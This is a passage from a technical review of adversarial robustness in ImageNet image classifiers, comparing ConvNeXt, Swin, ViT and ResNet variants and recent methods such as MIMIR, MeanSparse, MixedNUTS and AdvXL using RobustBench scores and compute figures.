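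Croce and Hein conjectured in 2022 that patches help against unseen attacks by reducing the number of dimensions. These results fit that conjecture only partly. L2 robustness falls as each first-layer filter covers more colour values, from 27 with a 3 × 3 kernel to 75 with 5 × 5 and 147 with 7 × 7. But the network with the patch stem has the lowest L2 score of the five, even though each filter in its stem covers only 48 values. Singh and colleagues call the reason for the stem's effect an open question.

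The measured benefit of individual components also differed between studies. In the 2022 experiments, a patch stem alone raised a ResNet-50's L2 score from 16.7% to 35.4%. In the early version of the 2023 study, it raised the score only from 16.1% to 20.0%, and depthwise convolutions then raised it to 32.9%. The studies used different training lengths and numbers of attack steps, so a result about one component may hold only for the recipe used to measure it.

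A test on a third architecture, InternImage, gave weak confirmation. InternImage is a convolutional network whose filters can shift their sampling points, and it has a convolutional stem by default. Replacing that stem with a patch stem left the L-infinity score at 47.0% but lowered the L2 score from 48.5% to 47.2% and the L1 score from 25.9% to 24.5%. These differences could be noise on 5,000 images.

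### Base-size networks and unseen attacks

The team trained its two base-size networks with convolutional stems for 250 epochs. It also ran the L2 and L1 attacks on the ARES-Bench models, and those results are the most direct comparison of ConvNeXt and Swin under attacks that neither was trained against.

| Network | Epochs, attack steps | Clean (%) | L-infinity (%) | L2 (%) | L1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
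| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 250, 2 | 76.30 | 54.66 | 56.30 | 32.06 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 250, 2 | 75.90 | 56.14 | 49.12 | 23.34 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 250, 3 | 75.18 | 56.28 | 49.40 | 23.60 |
| ConvNeXt-B, Liu and colleagues | 300, 3 | 76.02 | 55.82 | 44.68 | 21.23 |
| Swin-B, Liu and colleagues | 300, 3 | 76.16 | 56.16 | 47.86 | 23.91 |

Against the L-infinity attack used in training, ConvNeXt-B with two-step training leads ViT-B by 74 images out of 5,000, or about 1.5 standard errors if the test images are treated as separate samples. ViT-B leads by 359 images (7 standard errors) against L2 attacks and by 436 (almost 10) against L1 attacks, neither of which was used in training. The evidence for ViT-B's advantage on unseen attacks is therefore much stronger than the evidence for ConvNeXt-B's advantage on the L-infinity attack. Singh and colleagues conclude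 that there is no clear winner, but ViT-B looks like the better choice of the two for someone who can't predict the type of attack.

They also say the three-step ConvNeXt-B outperforms the ARES-Bench Swin-B. But it leads by only 6 images, and the two-step version trails Swin-B by one image, so the three networks are effectively tied.

Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B from ARES-Bench are tied against L-infinity attacks, but Swin-B leads by 3.2 points against L2 attacks and 2.7 against L1 attacks, neither of which was used in training. Both gaps are more than three standard errors. Liu and colleagues had tested L2 attacks only at radius 0.5, where Swin-B led by 1.2 points, and the gap is wider at the larger radius. Each network had only one training run.

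The training recipe affects these scores at least as much as the architecture does. Singh and colleagues' patch-stem ConvNeXt-B, trained for only 50 epochs, scored 48.5% against L2 attacks, slightly above Swin-B and almost 4 points above the ARES-Bench ConvNeXt-B. Longer training may even lower these scores. Going from 50 to 250 epochs raised the convolutional-stem ConvNeXt-B's score by 1.8 points against L-infinity attacks but lowered it by 0.9 against L2 and by 1.4 against L1. ViT-B improved against all three with longer training.

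The team lacked the computing resources to train a Swin. Swin starts with the same kind of 4 × 4 patches as ConvNeXt, so the two-layer stem should fit it easily, but this study doesn't show whether it would help.

### Larger test images

Ordinary ImageNet networks often classify more accurately when the test images have a somewhat higher resolution than the training images. It was hard to predict whether this would hold for robust networks, because an attacker can change 31% more colour values in an image of 256 × 256 pixels than in one of 224 × 224.

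The networks still became more robust without further training. At 256 pixels, ConvNeXt-B with the convolutional stem reached 76.9% clean and 57.3% robust accuracy. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the same weights at several resolutions and perturbation radii.

| Attack radius | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
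| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6/255 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

At radius 4/255, increasing the resolution from 224 to 256 pixels raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.2. The network keeps about three quarters of its clean accuracy under attack at both resolutions, so most of the robust gain probably comes from generally better recognition. At 8/255, the attacker's extra freedom starts to outweigh that benefit above 256 pixels.

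Other architectures also did best at 256 or 288 pixels. ViT-B with the stem rose from 54.7% to 55.8%, and ConvNeXt-T with the stem from 49.5% to 50.8%. The 57.3% score is therefore no evidence that ConvNeXt-B is more robust than Swin-B, whose 56.16% comes from 224-pixel images and might also rise with larger ones. Larger images also require more compute per classification.

For L2 attacks, a comparison across resolutions needs a choice about the radius. With d colour values and an L2 radius of ε₂, an attack that spreads its changes evenly can alter each value by

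$$\frac{\epsilon_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

With a fixed L2 radius, an attacker can change each pixel value less, on average, in a larger image. Singh and colleagues therefore increased the radius in proportion to the image's side length, which keeps the average change per value constant. With this scaling, higher resolution hardly improved L2 robustness.

### Radius 8/255

Earlier groups had trained ImageNet networks for radius 8/255 from scratch. Singh and colleagues instead took networks they had already trained at 4/255 and fine-tuned them for 25 epochs at 8/255, with a tenth of the original peak learning rate.

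ConvNeXt-B with the convolutional stem, starting from the 50-epoch version, reached 71.7% clean and 33.2% robust accuracy at 8/255. The previous best was the XCiT-L12 that Debenedetti and colleagues had trained for 110 epochs at that radius, with 69.2% clean and 28.7% robust accuracy. The much smaller ConvNeXt-T with the stem reached 29.6% robust accuracy, slightly more than XCiT-L12, and ViT-S with the stem reached 28.2%.

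Fine-tuning accounts for only part of the robust accuracy at 8/255. The 250-epoch ConvNeXt-B already scored 30.4%, more than XCiT-L12, without having trained at that radius. Fine-tuning added roughly 3 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points.

The team then fine-tuned the 8/255 networks on smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-B reached 93.6% clean and 58.2% robust accuracy, against 91.7% and 57.6% for XCiT-L12. On CIFAR-100, which has equally small images in 100 classes, ConvNeXt-B's clean accuracy was 4 points higher than XCiT-L12's, but its robust accuracy was almost 1 point lower. A network that is more robust on ImageNet evidently isn't always more robust after fine-tuning on very small images.

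### Why ARES-Bench found almost no benefit from pre-training

Liu and colleagues had reported that pre-training raised Swin-B's robust accuracy by only 0.1 points. Singh and colleagues based their recipe on pre-training, with gains of 4.5 points for ConvNeXt-T and 7.3 for ViT-S. However, the experiments measure different things.

| Network | Starting weights compared | Epochs | Augmentation | Change in robust accuracy (points) |
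|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, Singh and colleagues | Random → ImageNet | 50 | Random cropping | +4.5 |
| ViT-S, Singh and colleagues | Random → ImageNet | 50 | Random cropping | +7.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T, Singh and colleagues | ImageNet → ImageNet-21K | 50 | Heavy | +0.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T, Singh and colleagues | ImageNet → ImageNet-21K | 300 | Heavy | −0.3 |
| ViT-B, Singh and colleagues | ImageNet → ImageNet-21K | 50 | Heavy | −0.4 |
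| Swin-B, Liu and colleagues | Random → ImageNet-21K | 300 from random weights | Heavy, without CutMix | +0.1 |

The studies differ most in their baselines. The random-weight networks in the 2023 ablation trained for 50 epochs with two attack steps, or 150 passes per image, and were probably far from their best. The random-weight Swin-B had 1,200 passes. Pre-training helps a great deal when a network gets only 150 passes, but may add almost nothing when it gets 1,200. The training curves in ARES-Bench support this, since the pre-trained Swin-B had caught up with the random-weight one by epoch 100.

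The pre-training data can't explain the disagreement. Switching to weights pre-trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K changed robust accuracy by less than half a point in all three tests by Singh and colleagues. Neither team found that more pre-training data makes the final network noticeably more robust.

The results for base-size ConvNeXts suggest that pre-training mainly saves adversarial training time. With clean initialisation, 150 passes gave 54.34%, and 1,000 passes with the new stem gave 56.28%. The ARES-Bench ConvNeXt-B reached 55.82% with 1,200. In this comparison, clean initialisation adds at most about half a point at the end of a long run, and that difference also includes the effects of the stem and other settings.

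The question is more open for ViT. A ViT-B with clean initialisation and a convolutional stem scored 54.66% after 250 epochs. The ARES-Bench ViT-B, which started from random weights, scored 49.7% after 300 epochs, on the easier set of 1,000 images. But the 300-epoch ViT-B of 2022 reached about 53.5% with a different recipe, so starting weights are only one possible cause of the gap. Neither team trained a ViT for 300 epochs from both random and clean weights with everything else equal.

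## 2024 to 2026: new methods on the same backbones, and web-scale transformers

The best ImageNet score on RobustBench has barely risen since early 2023. In the May 2026 copy of the model list that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software, the top network has 59.68% robust accuracy. The Swin-L that Liu and colleagues trained in February 2023 is second with 59.56%, a difference of six images out of 5,000.

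Most of the newer entries near the top come from methods that add something to a Swin or ConvNeXt. In *MIMIR*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) pre-train a network on attacked images with most of the picture hidden. MeanSparse suppresses small variations inside an already trained network. *MixedNUTS* (2024) combines a robust network with a more accurate ordinary one. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues (2024) train without attacks and penalise large gradients instead.

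| Place | Network | Training or method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L | MIMIR | 78.62 | 59.68 |
| 2 | Swin-L | Liu and colleagues | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| 3 | Swin-L | MeanSparse | 78.80 | 58.92 |
| 4 | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | MixedNUTS | 81.48 | 58.50 |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L | Liu and colleagues | 78.02 | 58.48 |
| 6 | ConvNeXt-L | MeanSparse | 77.92 | 58.22 |
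| 7 | ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 77.00 | 57.70 |
| 8 | Swin-B | Liu and colleagues | 76.16 | 56.16 |
| 9 | ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 75.90 | 56.14 |
| 10 | Swin-B | MIMIR | 76.62 | 55.90 |
| 11 | ConvNeXt-B | Liu and colleagues | 76.02 | 55.82 |
| 12 | ViT-B, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 76.30 | 54.66 |
| 13 | Swin-L | Input-gradient penalty | 79.36 | 53.82 |

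Swin and ConvNeXt models hold the first eleven places. The best single ConvNeXt is still the February 2023 model. A ConvNeXt-L with Singh and colleagues' convolutional stem scores 39 images lower.

The list covers only networks in RobustBench's public collection. According to Croce and colleagues, the full ranking includes a few networks that are missing from the collection because they have not been added yet or their developers prefer to keep them out. The newest ImageNet entries date from September 2024, so the list includes no work from 2025 or 2026. It also lacks AdvXL, a 2024 project whose largest transformer scored about 71%.

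### MIMIR: reconstructing clean images from attacked ones

MIMIR adds an adversarial attack to the kind of masked pre-training that Woo and colleagues used for ConvNeXt V2. The encoder, which later becomes the classifier, receives an attacked image x + δ with 75% of its patches removed. It turns the remaining patches into features z, and a small decoder is trained to reconstruct the original image x from them. Because the target does not contain δ, the encoder has to keep the image content and discard the perturbation.

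This stage has no class labels, so Xu and colleagues design the attack to increase the reconstruction error instead. It takes a single PGD step at radius 8/255 and changes only the visible patches. After 800 epochs, they discard the decoder, add a classification layer and continue with ordinary adversarial training at 4/255.

The pre-training loss has two terms:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x, x_{\mathrm{re}}) + \lambda\, I(x+\delta,\, z)$$

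The first is the mean squared error between the original and the reconstruction. The second penalises mutual information, which measures how much information the features contain about the attacked image. Exact mutual information is hard to compute for such large vectors, so the team uses HSIC, a simpler measure of statistical dependence.

Xu and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound. Suppose an ordinary classifier F labels both the attacked image and its reconstruction, and let p be the probability that the two labels differ. A high p is desirable here, because the attack has presumably fooled F on the first image, and a good reconstruction should no longer contain the attack. With K classes,

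$$I(x+\delta, z) \;\ge\; H(F) - H_b(p) - p\log_2(K-1)$$

where H(F) is the uncertainty about the label of the attacked image, in bits, and H_b(p) is the uncertainty about whether the labels differ. For ten equally likely classes, the features must carry at least 3.3 bits if the labels always agree, but only about 0.7 bits if they differ half the time. Squeezing the information therefore forces the labels apart.

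The bound is a weak justification, though. It reaches zero at p = 0.9, the value given by a reconstruction with a completely random label, so an encoder that discards the whole image fully satisfies the penalty. Only the reconstruction error prevents this, and the balance between the two terms affects robustness. On CIFAR-10, a tiny ViT kept 47.60% accuracy under a PGD attack with λ = 0.00001, but only 43.17% with λ = 0.001.

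A second argument in the paper assumes that the perturbation δ is independent of the image, but MIMIR's attack computes δ from the image.

The experiments are more informative than the theory. Xu and colleagues built up the method on ViT-S and fine-tuned for 100 epochs in every row except the last.

| Pre-training of ViT-S | Attack in fine-tuning | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
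| None | 1-step PGD | 66.02 | 31.40 |
| Ordinary classification | 1-step PGD | 67.04 | 33.70 |
| Masked, clean images | 1-step PGD | 69.98 | 35.64 |
| MIMIR | 1-step PGD | 71.02 | 37.22 |
| Masked, attacked images, no information penalty | 2-step PGD | 69.96 | 36.90 |
| MIMIR | 2-step PGD | 70.78 | 38.16 |
| MIMIR | 2-step APGD | 68.78 | 42.86 |
| MIMIR | 2-step APGD, 300 epochs | 71.00 | 46.10 |

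With two-step PGD, the information penalty adds 1.3 points. Without the penalty, one-step fine-tuning led to catastrophic overfitting and a score of 19.32%. The full MIMIR method adds 3.5 points over ordinary pre-training. Replacing PGD with APGD in fine-tuning adds 4.7 points, more than the full method does, but lowers clean accuracy by 2 points.

### Where MIMIR helps

The benefit depends heavily on the architecture. Here are the team's RobustBench-style scores next to the best earlier result they list for each network.

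| Network | Earlier robust accuracy (%) | With MIMIR (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.04 | 46.10 | +2.06 |
| ViT-B | 50.30 | 54.28 | +3.98 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 48.08 | 48.44 | +0.36 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 54.66 | 54.04 | −0.62 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.60 | 48.76 | +0.16 |
| Swin-B | 56.16 | 55.90 | −0.26 |
| Swin-L | 59.56 | 59.68 | +0.12 |

Masked pre-training improves plain ViTs by a few points and leaves the other models' results unchanged. Pre-training the convolutional stem along with the rest of the network changes the two stem results to 48.09% and 55.08%, but the overall pattern is the same. Plain ViTs may benefit more because masked pre-training teaches a network how neighbouring parts of an image fit together, which convolutions and local windows partly build in.

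Even the gain for ViT-B may be smaller than it looks. Xu and colleagues list Singh and colleagues' earlier ViT-B as trained for 300 epochs, with scores of 50.30% against L-infinity attacks and 52.12% against L2 attacks. Singh and colleagues reported almost the same scores, 50.0% and 52.1%, after only 50 epochs. If the baseline is the 50-epoch model, part of the 4-point gain comes from longer training. The 300-epoch ViT-B of 2022 reached about 53.5% without MIMIR, so MIMIR's gain over that model is less than a point.

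ViT-S improves most against attacks that were not used in its training. The version with 46.16% L-infinity accuracy scores 49.12% against L2 attacks of radius 2, compared with 37.52% for the earlier ViT-S. This 11.6-point gain is nearly as large as the one Singh and colleagues got by changing the stem. Xu and colleagues do not report this comparison for Swin or ConvNeXt.

A lead of six images is too small to rank the two Swin-Ls, but MIMIR may reduce the compute needed for training. The MIMIR Swin-L was fine-tuned for 100 epochs, while the recipe of Liu and colleagues uses 300 epochs of adversarial training. MIMIR's pre-training takes 1,600 passes per image, but each covers only a quarter of the patches, so it uses roughly as much compute as 400 full passes, leaving out the decoder. Fine-tuning adds 300 or 400 more, depending on whether the attack has two steps or three. The total is about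 two thirds of the 1,200 passes in the older recipe.

The 2023 Swin-L may have started from ImageNet-21K weights. Xu and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch and matched its score of 59.6%, so a Swin-L evidently doesn't need those weights to reach that score.

Their paper also contains a rare measurement of how much robust accuracy varies between training runs. Three runs of ViT-S on ImageNet averaged 42.44% under a PGD attack, with a standard deviation of 0.08 points. Assuming normally distributed scores, so few runs are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.04 to 0.5 points. Luck in training can't explain the 1.08-point gap between the Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L of 2023 if large networks vary by only 0.08 points, but it is still a plausible explanation if they vary by 0.5.

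### MeanSparse and the attack that removed its gain

MeanSparse requires no retraining. It inserts an extra operation next to the activation functions of a finished, adversarially trained network. For each channel it uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values that the channel normally takes, and it replaces every value a close to the mean with the mean itself:

$$a \;\mapsto\; \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

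If a channel has a mean of 0.50 and the threshold ασ is 0.10, a value of 0.56 becomes 0.50 and a value of 0.65 stays the same. The idea is that small deviations contribute little to recognising the object, but an attacker can combine many of them. Clean accuracy drops by only 0.12 points for Swin-L and 0.10 for ConvNeXt-L.

MeanSparse's developers reported that it raised Swin-L's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.56% to 59.64% and set a record on CIFAR-10. In the RobustBench list, however, the MeanSparse versions score lower than the unmodified networks.

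The reason is in the footnotes to the CIFAR rankings. Inside the threshold, the new operation's output is constant, so its derivative is zero and no gradient passes through it. APGD then loses part of the information it needs, although the network may be no harder to fool. This is a form of gradient masking. A standard remedy is BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). The attacker runs the real network forwards, but when computing gradients replaces the operation with a similar smooth one, such as one that returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong but point in a useful direction.

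RobustBench attributes the lower CIFAR-10 scores to both versions of APGD combined with BPDA, and RobustBench gives the same explanation for CIFAR-100.

| Network and dataset | Unmodified (%) | MeanSparse, AutoAttack (%) | MeanSparse, lowest known score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
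| Swin-L, ImageNet | 59.56 | 59.64 | 58.92 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 58.48 | – | 58.22 |

In all three CIFAR cases, an apparent gain of 1 to 2 points becomes a loss. The ImageNet scores follow the same pattern, and the same attack probably produced them. Swin-L scores 32 images lower than its unmodified version and ConvNeXt-L 13 images lower, so MeanSparse appears to have made both networks slightly less robust, or at best made no difference.

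AutoAttack's automatic warning did not catch this. RobustBench's column for potentially unreliable AutoAttack scores doesn't flag the MeanSparse networks on CIFAR-10, even though the better attack lowered one network's score by more than 3 points. The warning depends on Square Attack, which may find no extra errors in a network that really is fairly robust. An unflagged score is therefore safe to trust for a plain Swin or ConvNeXt, but much less so for a network with an unusual operation.

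### MixedNUTS: one network for accuracy and one for robustness

The robust Swin-L has 78.92% clean accuracy, while the ordinary Swin-L that started from ImageNet-22K reaches 86.3%. MixedNUTS tries to recover some of the difference by running two networks on every image and mixing their class probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{accurate}}(x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}(x)$$

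For ImageNet, the accurate network is a ConvNeXtV2-L and the robust one is a Swin-L. The combination is not evidence of whether convolution and attention complement each other, because only the Swin-L is included for its robustness.

The mixture can withstand an attack that fools the accurate network if the robust network is confident enough in the right answer. As a hypothetical example, suppose the robust network's weight α is 0.6, and the attacked accurate network gives "boat" a probability of 1 for a picture of a dog. If the robust network gives "dog" 0.9 and "boat" 0.05, the mixture gives them 0.54 and 0.43, and the answer is right. If the robust network gives them 0.6 and 0.1, the mixture gives them 0.36 and 0.46, and the attack succeeds.

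On a clean image, the accurate network should instead override the robust one when the robust one is wrong. This is harder the more confident the robust network is in its wrong prediction.

So the robust network should be very confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. Robust networks already behave this way to some extent, and *MixedNUTS* strengthens the tendency by applying a nonlinear function to the logits before mixing. A grid search sets the function's three parameters, so no network needs further training. The transformation hardly changes the robust network's own accuracy, but the change in its confidence improves the mixture.

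Compared with the robust Swin-L alone, the mixture classifies 128 more clean images correctly and 53 fewer attacked ones. That's a reasonable trade for someone who expects attacks to be rare. The mixture has 394.5 million parameters, twice as many as Swin-L, and needs at least twice the computation per image.

The trade-off was much better on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rose from 75.22% to 83.08% while robust accuracy fell only from 42.66% to 41.80%. An earlier method, which trained a third network to control how the other two were mixed, had reached 85.21% clean accuracy but only 38.72% robust accuracy.

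A mixture could also hide gradients from an attacker, as MeanSparse does. MixedNUTS reports its own test for this, using an adapted AutoAttack. According to RobustBench, that attack lowered the CIFAR-10 score from 70.08% to 69.71%, a much smaller correction than MeanSparse needed.

### Robustness without training on attacks

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues never show the network an attacked image. They train on clean images and add a penalty on the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixel values:

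$$L(x,y) + \lambda\,\|g\|_1, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x,y)$$

The L1 norm is the natural choice against L-infinity attacks. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by approximately

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker can choose every δᵢ freely between −ε and ε. The best choice is ε wherever the gradient is positive and −ε wherever it is negative, which makes the sum equal to

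$$\epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

Keeping this norm small therefore limits the damage from the strongest possible attack, if the linear approximation holds across the whole L-infinity box. Adversarial training doesn't need that assumption because it computes the loss at the attacked image.

The approximation is good only if the gradient changes slowly between the original image and the edge of the box. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the method works on architectures with smooth nonlinear functions. ReLU has a kink at zero, so a network built from it can have a small gradient at the image and a much larger one a short distance away. Swin and ConvNeXt both use the smoother GELU, so they should suit the gradient penalty, though the only models on the RobustBench list trained this way are Swins.

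The Swin-L reaches 53.82% robust accuracy and the Swin-B 51.56%, which is 5.7 and 4.6 points below the corresponding models of Liu and colleagues. Clean accuracy is 0.4 points higher than theirs for Swin-L and 1.6 points higher for Swin-B. The team describes the results as close to the state of the art, which overstates them given a gap of about 5 points. Still, both networks keep over 90% of the robust accuracy of their adversarially trained counterparts and beat every XCiT and ResNet in the list. Controlling the gradient at the clean image can apparently achieve most of what adversarial training does on these backbones.

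The same study also tested a property of gradients unrelated to their size. In robust networks, the gradient tends to follow the edges of objects. Training a network to have such gradients gave about 60% of the best robust performance. This is far too low to compete in the ranking, but it is surprising that the method works at all.

### AdvXL: adversarial training on web-scale data

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang and colleagues (2024) increased the size of the network and the amount of data, whereas the methods so far have changed how a network trains on ImageNet or what happens to it afterwards. They were encouraged by earlier work on CIFAR-10, where 50 million additional images had helped to set records, and on ImageNet, where Liu and colleagues, among others, had done well with larger networks such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L.

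AdvXL, the team's training framework, limits the compute spent on attacks by splitting training into two stages. In the first, longer stage, the network sees fewer patches per image, for instance because the images are smaller, and the attack is weak. Halving an image's height and width leaves a quarter of the patches, and using one attack step instead of three halves the number of passes. Together, these changes would cut the compute per image to about an eighth. The second, much shorter stage uses full-size images and stronger attacks.

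Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses CLIP's text network to turn each caption into a vector. The image network learns to produce a matching vector for the attacked image. For classification, the text network can also turn the 1,000 ImageNet class names into vectors, and each image gets the class whose vector is closest to its own.

The largest network, ViT-g, is a plain vision transformer with about a billion parameters. After training on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned images, its ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack was 11.4 points above the previous L-infinity record, which puts it at about 71%. It exceeded the previous L2 and L1 records by 14.2 and 12.9 points, and no other change since February 2023 has produced gains close to these.

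ViT-g has about five times as many parameters as Swin-L and trained on roughly a thousand times as many images as ImageNet contains, so the jump should not be credited to the plain ViT design. At base size, AdvXL has no visible advantage. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, AdvXL's ViT-B has 53.0% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, while their own ViT-B has 54.28% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. A small network may be unable to make use of so much data.

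No Swin or ConvNeXt in RobustBench's list was adversarially trained on anywhere near that much data, so the list can't show how they would compare with ViT-g on equal terms. CIFAR-10 offers some indirect evidence, because researchers have added millions of synthetic images from generative models to its 50,000 real ones. WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network, has 60.73% robust accuracy at radius 8/255 with 1 million synthetic images, 63.38% with 100 million, and 67.31% with only 20 million from a better generator. The training methods also differed, but the score rose by more than 6 points with the same architecture.

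The five best CIFAR-10 networks are all WideResNets or variants of them, and all were trained on between 50 million and 300 million synthetic images. So convolutional networks can use a lot of extra data in adversarial training, at least on very small images.

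## Robust accuracy per FLOP across architecture families

The top networks on RobustBench are also among the largest there. Swin-L uses 34.5 billion multiply-adds per image, more than eight times as many as a ResNet-50, so some of its lead comes from its size. A fair comparison of architecture families requires networks that use about the same amount of computation.

A comparison across architecture families should also include the best recent ResNets. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained more than 150 ImageNet models to find out which design choices make a ResNet robust, and used the results to build the RobArch networks. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) then reduced the findings to a few rules and used them to redesign wide ResNets, which RobustBench lists as RaWideResNets.

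### Four levels of computation

| Group | Network | FLOPs (G) | Epochs | Attack steps | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 4.5 G | ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 90 | 3 | 35.0 |
| | XCiT-S12 | 4.8 | 110 | 1 | 41.8 |
| | RobArch-S | 6.3 | 110 | 3 | 44.1 |
| | ViT-S, convolutional stem | 5.0 | 300 | 2 | 48.1 |
| | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 4.6 | 300 | 2 | 49.5 |
| Near 8.5 G | WideResNet-50-2 | 11.4 | 90 | 3 | 38.1 |
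| | ResNet-101 | 7.9 | 90 | 3 | 41.0 |
| | XCiT-M12 | 8.5 | 110 | 1 | 45.2 |
| | ViT-M, convolutional stem | 8.4 | 50 | 2 | 48.8 |
| | ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 8.8 | 50 | 2 | 52.4 |
| | Swin-S | 8.7 | 300 | 3 | 55.6 (1,000 images) |
| Near 16 G | XCiT-L12 | 19.0 | 110 | 2 | 47.6 |
| | RobArch-L | 25.7 | 100 | 3 | 48.9 |
| | RaWideResNet-101-2 | – | – | – | 48.9 |
| | ViT-B, convolutional stem | 17.9 | 250 | 2 | 54.7 |
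| | ConvNeXt-B | 15.4 | 300 | 3 | 55.8 |
| | ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 16.0 | 250 | 2 | 56.1 |
| | Swin-B | 15.5 | 300 | 3 | 56.2 |
| Near 34 G | ConvNeXt-L | 34.4 | 300 | 3 | 58.5 |
| | Swin-L | 34.5 | 300 | 3 | 59.6 |

All scores except Swin-S's come from RobustBench's 5,000 images. Swin-S has a score only on the easier set of 1,000 images, where the ConvNeXt-S from the same study reached 54.3%. Singh and colleagues trained the networks with convolutional stems, and Liu and colleagues trained the Swins and the other ConvNeXts. The epoch counts for the two L networks assume that both started from random weights.

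Most of the FLOPs and schedules in the table come from a comparison by Singh and colleagues. They list 100 epochs for the ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 of Salman and colleagues, and one attack step for XCiT-L12. The table instead uses the original teams' figures of 90 epochs and two steps.

That comparison gives no FLOPs figure for RaWideResNet-101-2, but we can estimate it roughly from the ordinary WideResNet-101-2. That network has 17 more blocks than WideResNet-50-2, each needing about 0.67 billion operations, which brings its total to about 23 billion. RaWideResNet-101-2 therefore probably belongs next to RobArch-L, between the last two groups.

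ConvNeXt or Swin comes first in every group. ConvNeXt-T even scores slightly higher than RobArch-L, which needs 5.6 times the computation. (Singh and colleagues give the ratio as 3.6 for both parameters and FLOPs, but by their own figures that is only the parameter ratio.)

The table mixes training recipes, and a change of recipe alone can shift a network's robust accuracy by 10 points. *RobustART* (2021), an earlier ImageNet benchmark, addressed this by training different architectures with the same techniques, and then the same architecture with different techniques. Liu and colleagues object that the shared settings left the networks well below the best known scores. A shared recipe can also suit one family better than another, as the comparison of ConvNeXt and ViT below shows.

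### Points gained per doubling

Dividing robust accuracy by FLOPs almost always favours the smallest network, because accuracy can't grow in proportion to computation. A network that used eight times as much computation as ConvNeXt-T would need nearly 400% accuracy to match its ratio. The ResNet-18 in the list that Croce and colleagues maintain has 25.3% robust accuracy and needs about 1.8 billion operations, or 14 percentage points per billion. ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem gets 10.8 and Swin-L gets 1.7. This measure would therefore rank one of the least robust networks in the list as the best.

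It is more useful to ask how many points a family gains when its computation doubles. For two networks with robust accuracies A₁ and A₂ and computation F₁ and F₂, the gain per doubling is

$$g = \frac{A_2 - A_1}{\log_2(F_2/F_1)}$$

| Family and training | Networks | Ratio of FLOPs | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | ResNet-50 → WideResNet-50-2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
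| RobArch | S → L | 4.1 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| XCiT | S12 → L12 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| ViT, convolutional stem, 50 epochs | S → B | 3.6 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| ConvNeXt, convolutional stem, 50 epochs | T → B | 3.5 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| ViT, convolutional stem, 250–300 epochs | S → B | 3.6 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| ConvNeXt, convolutional stem, 250–300 epochs | T → B | 3.5 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| ConvNeXt, ARES-Bench | B → L | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
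| Swin, ARES-Bench | B → L | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

The gain per doubling of FLOPs seems to shrink as networks grow. In the 50-epoch runs, ConvNeXt gained 5.3 points per doubling from T to S but only 2.3 from S to B. Swin gained more per doubling than ConvNeXt from B to L, but this is weak evidence that Swin scales better, because the comparison uses four networks, each with a standard error of about 0.7 points from the choice of test images alone.

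Swin-L leads ConvNeXt-L by 1.08 points of accuracy. If ConvNeXt kept gaining 2.3 points with each doubling of computation, it would need about 40% more computation to catch up.

### What RobArch and RaWideResNet add to a ResNet

To test so many designs, Peng and colleagues used a fast training recipe with 15 epochs and a one-step attack. They kept every variant near ResNet-50's 26 million parameters and measured accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack on the full ImageNet validation set. These scores are comparable with each other but not with AutoAttack scores.

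| Change to ResNet-50 | Accuracy under 10-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.4 |
| 7 × 7 kernels instead of 3 × 3 | 34.7 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 34.1 |
| 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks per stage instead of 3, 4, 6 and 3 | 33.3 |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 33.1 |
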